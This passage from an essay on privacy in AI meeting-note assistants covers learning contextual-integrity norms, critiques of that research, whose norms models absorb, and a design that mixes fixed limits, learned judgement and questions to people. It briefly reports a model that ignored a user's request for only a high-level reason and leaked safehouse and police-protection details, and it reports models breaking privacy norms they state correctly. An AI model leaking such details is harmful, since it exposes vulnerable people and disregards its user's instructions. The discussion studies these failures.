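If H is 20 times B, the correct cut-off is about 4.8%. But if users report half of the missing remarks and bystanders report 1% of the private ones (both rates are invented), the assistant will learn a cut-off of about 71% and keep many remarks that were probably off the record. Bystanders can't complain about notes they never see, and if they never report anything, the cut-off rises to 100% and the assistant keeps everything.

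Giving extra weight to bystanders' reports does nothing if there are none, so a developer would do better to privately ask everyone who attended a sample of meetings whether the notes contain something of theirs that they would rather leave out. Ana could then speak up. This still misses people who were discussed in their absence, and some of them can't be asked. For instance, asking the manager about notes of the team's complaints would reveal the complaints.

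### Whether learned norms are legitimate

The most fundamental objection to these methods is that none learns norms in Nissenbaum's sense. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, including CI-Bench, PrivacyLens, ConfAIde, AirGapAgent and the form-filling study. Most described flows with all five parameters, but only CI-Bench treated privacy as appropriate flow instead of as secrecy, data minimisation or legal compliance. None used established social norms as its standard, and none applied the second stage of the CI test, which can justify a flow that breaks a norm. As Taheri and colleagues summarise the complaint, researchers use the theory as a checklist.

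Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say that these works use laws or preferences as a substitute for norms. Laws are a poor substitute because a legal act, such as photographing a stranger on a train, can still violate privacy. Preferences can also mislead a model. Nissenbaum gives disease reporting as an example of a justified departure from confidentiality, but a model that learned from patients who dislike it would treat it as a violation.

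Tamber and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that human judgement is part of what defines a privacy violation. Lan's dissertation makes a more modest defence, arguing that even partial adherence to CI can make agents more trustworthy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also see some use in the existing work, but want researchers to stop claiming that it measures privacy as CI defines it.

The objection is right about what the models have learned, but it is a weaker argument against using them in an assistant. People could decide once whether sending summaries to absent managers serves the purposes of a project meeting, and the model would then apply their decision instead of carrying out the second stage for every remark. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest deliberation among groups such as academics, government representatives and industry professionals. For workplace recording, the employees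 whose speech ends up in the notes should take part too.

Their criticism of experimental methods is easier to address. Language models can change their answer when a question is reworded or its options appear in a different order, and none of the nine works controlled for either. Tamber and colleagues had their judge models compare each pair of messages in both orders, which controls for order but not wording.

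A common practice can also be a bad norm. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise interviews with 19 high school students, who were mostly comfortable with schools collecting their academic data, though about half felt uneasy about monitoring software. The interviewers, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty, warned that students who seem to accept a practice may only be complying, because they often have no choice. A model trained on what students put up with would classify the monitoring as acceptable.

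Constant recording could make this worse. As people get used to notetakers, surveys may show more acceptance, and assistants trained on those surveys would then record and share more. There is little direct evidence of such a cycle. In the survey by Abdi and colleagues, people who didn't use voice assistants were slightly more accepting than people who did, whereas we would expect the reverse if use made people more accepting. But a survey taken at one time can't show how attitudes change.

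In a newer survey of 598 people, also summarised by Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, participants who felt more resigned about their data rated flows of AI-generated information as less appropriate. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people who have given up objecting may still say what they think is right if a survey asks them that instead of what they would tolerate.

Developers could also keep old surveys for comparison and require someone to approve any change that lets an assistant share more. This would slow the cycle, but it would also preserve old norms that should change. For example, if a team had always expected people to explain their medical absences to everyone, an assistant tied to that norm would keep sharing the explanations after the team had changed its mind.

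### Whose norms the model learns

Norms learned from a majority can harm the people who differ from it. Sharing with a partner was acceptable in 71% of ratings, but Abdi and colleagues warn that partners and relatives sometimes use smart devices to spy on or abuse people. A default that lets partners see everything is most dangerous for people whose partners do this.

Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that people's privacy norms may legitimately differ, and that combining everyone's judgements into one reward can hide the disagreement. Their annotators lived in more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English.

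Taheri and colleagues' interviews with disabled adults illustrate what a majority might miss. The interviewees usually told assistants what they needed instead of naming a diagnosis, for example by asking for wheelchair-accessible date ideas. An assistant that had learned to treat any sign of disability as private might delete "we need a step-free venue" from a meeting summary, and the colleague who needed it might then be unable to get into the building.

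Workplaces also differ in what people need to discuss. Physicians at liver rounds have to discuss diagnoses, but a software team rarely has to. Lan's dissertation suggests adding constraints for each organisation, which would help a hospital with a privacy office. A team of four produces too few examples to learn from, and its manager would probably write the constraints.

However, overriding someone's preference is sometimes acceptable. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues stress that CI concerns the norms of a society, not personal taste. For example, a manager might want the notes to leave out every promise made to staff. An assistant that learned to please the manager would be worse than one that followed the majority.

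### Knowing a norm and breaking it

Even a model that has learned the right norm may not follow it. PrivacyLens found a gap between how models answer questions about a norm and how they act when carrying out an instruction, and MuPPET found the same gap in group chats. In a recent example from Tamber and colleagues, a user asked for a message that gave only a high-level reason for someone's absence, but Gemini 3.1 Pro included details of a safehouse and police protection.

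Training addresses this gap more directly than a better survey would, because the reward depends on the message the model writes, not on its stated opinion. The gap has narrowed but remains large, and more reasoning doesn't reliably close it. After the same privacy training, an ordinary Llama model completed 62.5% of Lan and colleagues' test tasks without a leak or an omission, compared with 45.3% for a version built for step-by-step reasoning. Lan suspects that the reasoning model's earlier training had focused too narrowly on science and code.

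### Fixed limits, learned judgement and questions

If a model sometimes breaks norms it knows, it shouldn't be the only protection against the most serious leaks. A mixed arrangement would use fixed limits for a few severe cases and learned judgement for the rest, and have the assistant ask a person when it was unsure. CONCORD, the owner-only assistant, already works roughly like this. Lan's dissertation proposes combining a trained model with an outside gatekeeper like AirGapAgent's, but leaves the experiment to future work.

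The cost of an interruption determines when asking is worthwhile. Let p now be the probability that sending a passage would be a leak, H the harm of the leak, B the loss from withholding a useful passage, and C the cost of a question. If the person's answer settles the matter, the assistant should ask when

C < pH and C < (1 − p)B.

When H is 20 times B and the burden of a question is 0.3B, the assistant should ask whenever p is between 1.5% and 70%. If the burden is 0.9B, the range shrinks to between 4.5% and 10%, and above about 0.95B asking is never worthwhile. Collecting the questions and sending each person one short message after the meeting reduces the burden of each question, so the assistant can ask about many more passages.

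An assistant that asked people about every disputed item could still become as annoying as the permission requests in the 2022 study. In the study by Tamber and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time. That rate would result if opinion was evenly split on about 43% of the messages and unanimous on the rest. However, the messages were unusually hard cases, and the disagreement may have been spread over more of them, with fewer evenly split.

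In the project meeting, suppose that the employer adopts the earlier health rule as a fixed limit and drops the rule against sending passages to people who were absent. The arrangement would work roughly like this:

| Passage | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request for medical leave | Fixed limit | Not sent to anyone else unless Ana agrees |
| The new deadline, to Dev and the manager | Learned judgement | Sent |
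| Ben's warning about the release, to Dev | Learned judgement | Sent |
| Ben's application for another job, to the manager | Learned judgement | Withheld, if the model recognises the confidence |
| "Ben will do Ana's testing in March" | Question to Ana | Sent if she agrees |

This keeps the main advantages of fixed rules where they matter most. Ana can read the limit in advance, her manager can't talk the assistant out of it, and somebody is responsible for it. It also keeps the main advantage of learning, since Ben's warning reaches Dev that evening even though nobody wrote a rule for it.

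The assistant can still make confident mistakes, because it asks only when its confidence is low. If it mistakes Ben's job application for ordinary staffing news, it will tell the manager without asking Ben. The fixed limit has the same weakness, because a model still has to recognise that a remark is about health. After such a mistake, the employer could add job applications to the fixed limits, but only if Ben found out how the manager knew.

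Some people will never be asked whether their information can be shared. If Chloe lets the assistant tell the manager that she is caring for her father, his poor health goes into her employer's records. The health rule strictly requires his agreement, but the assistant cannot reach him, so in practice Chloe will answer for him.
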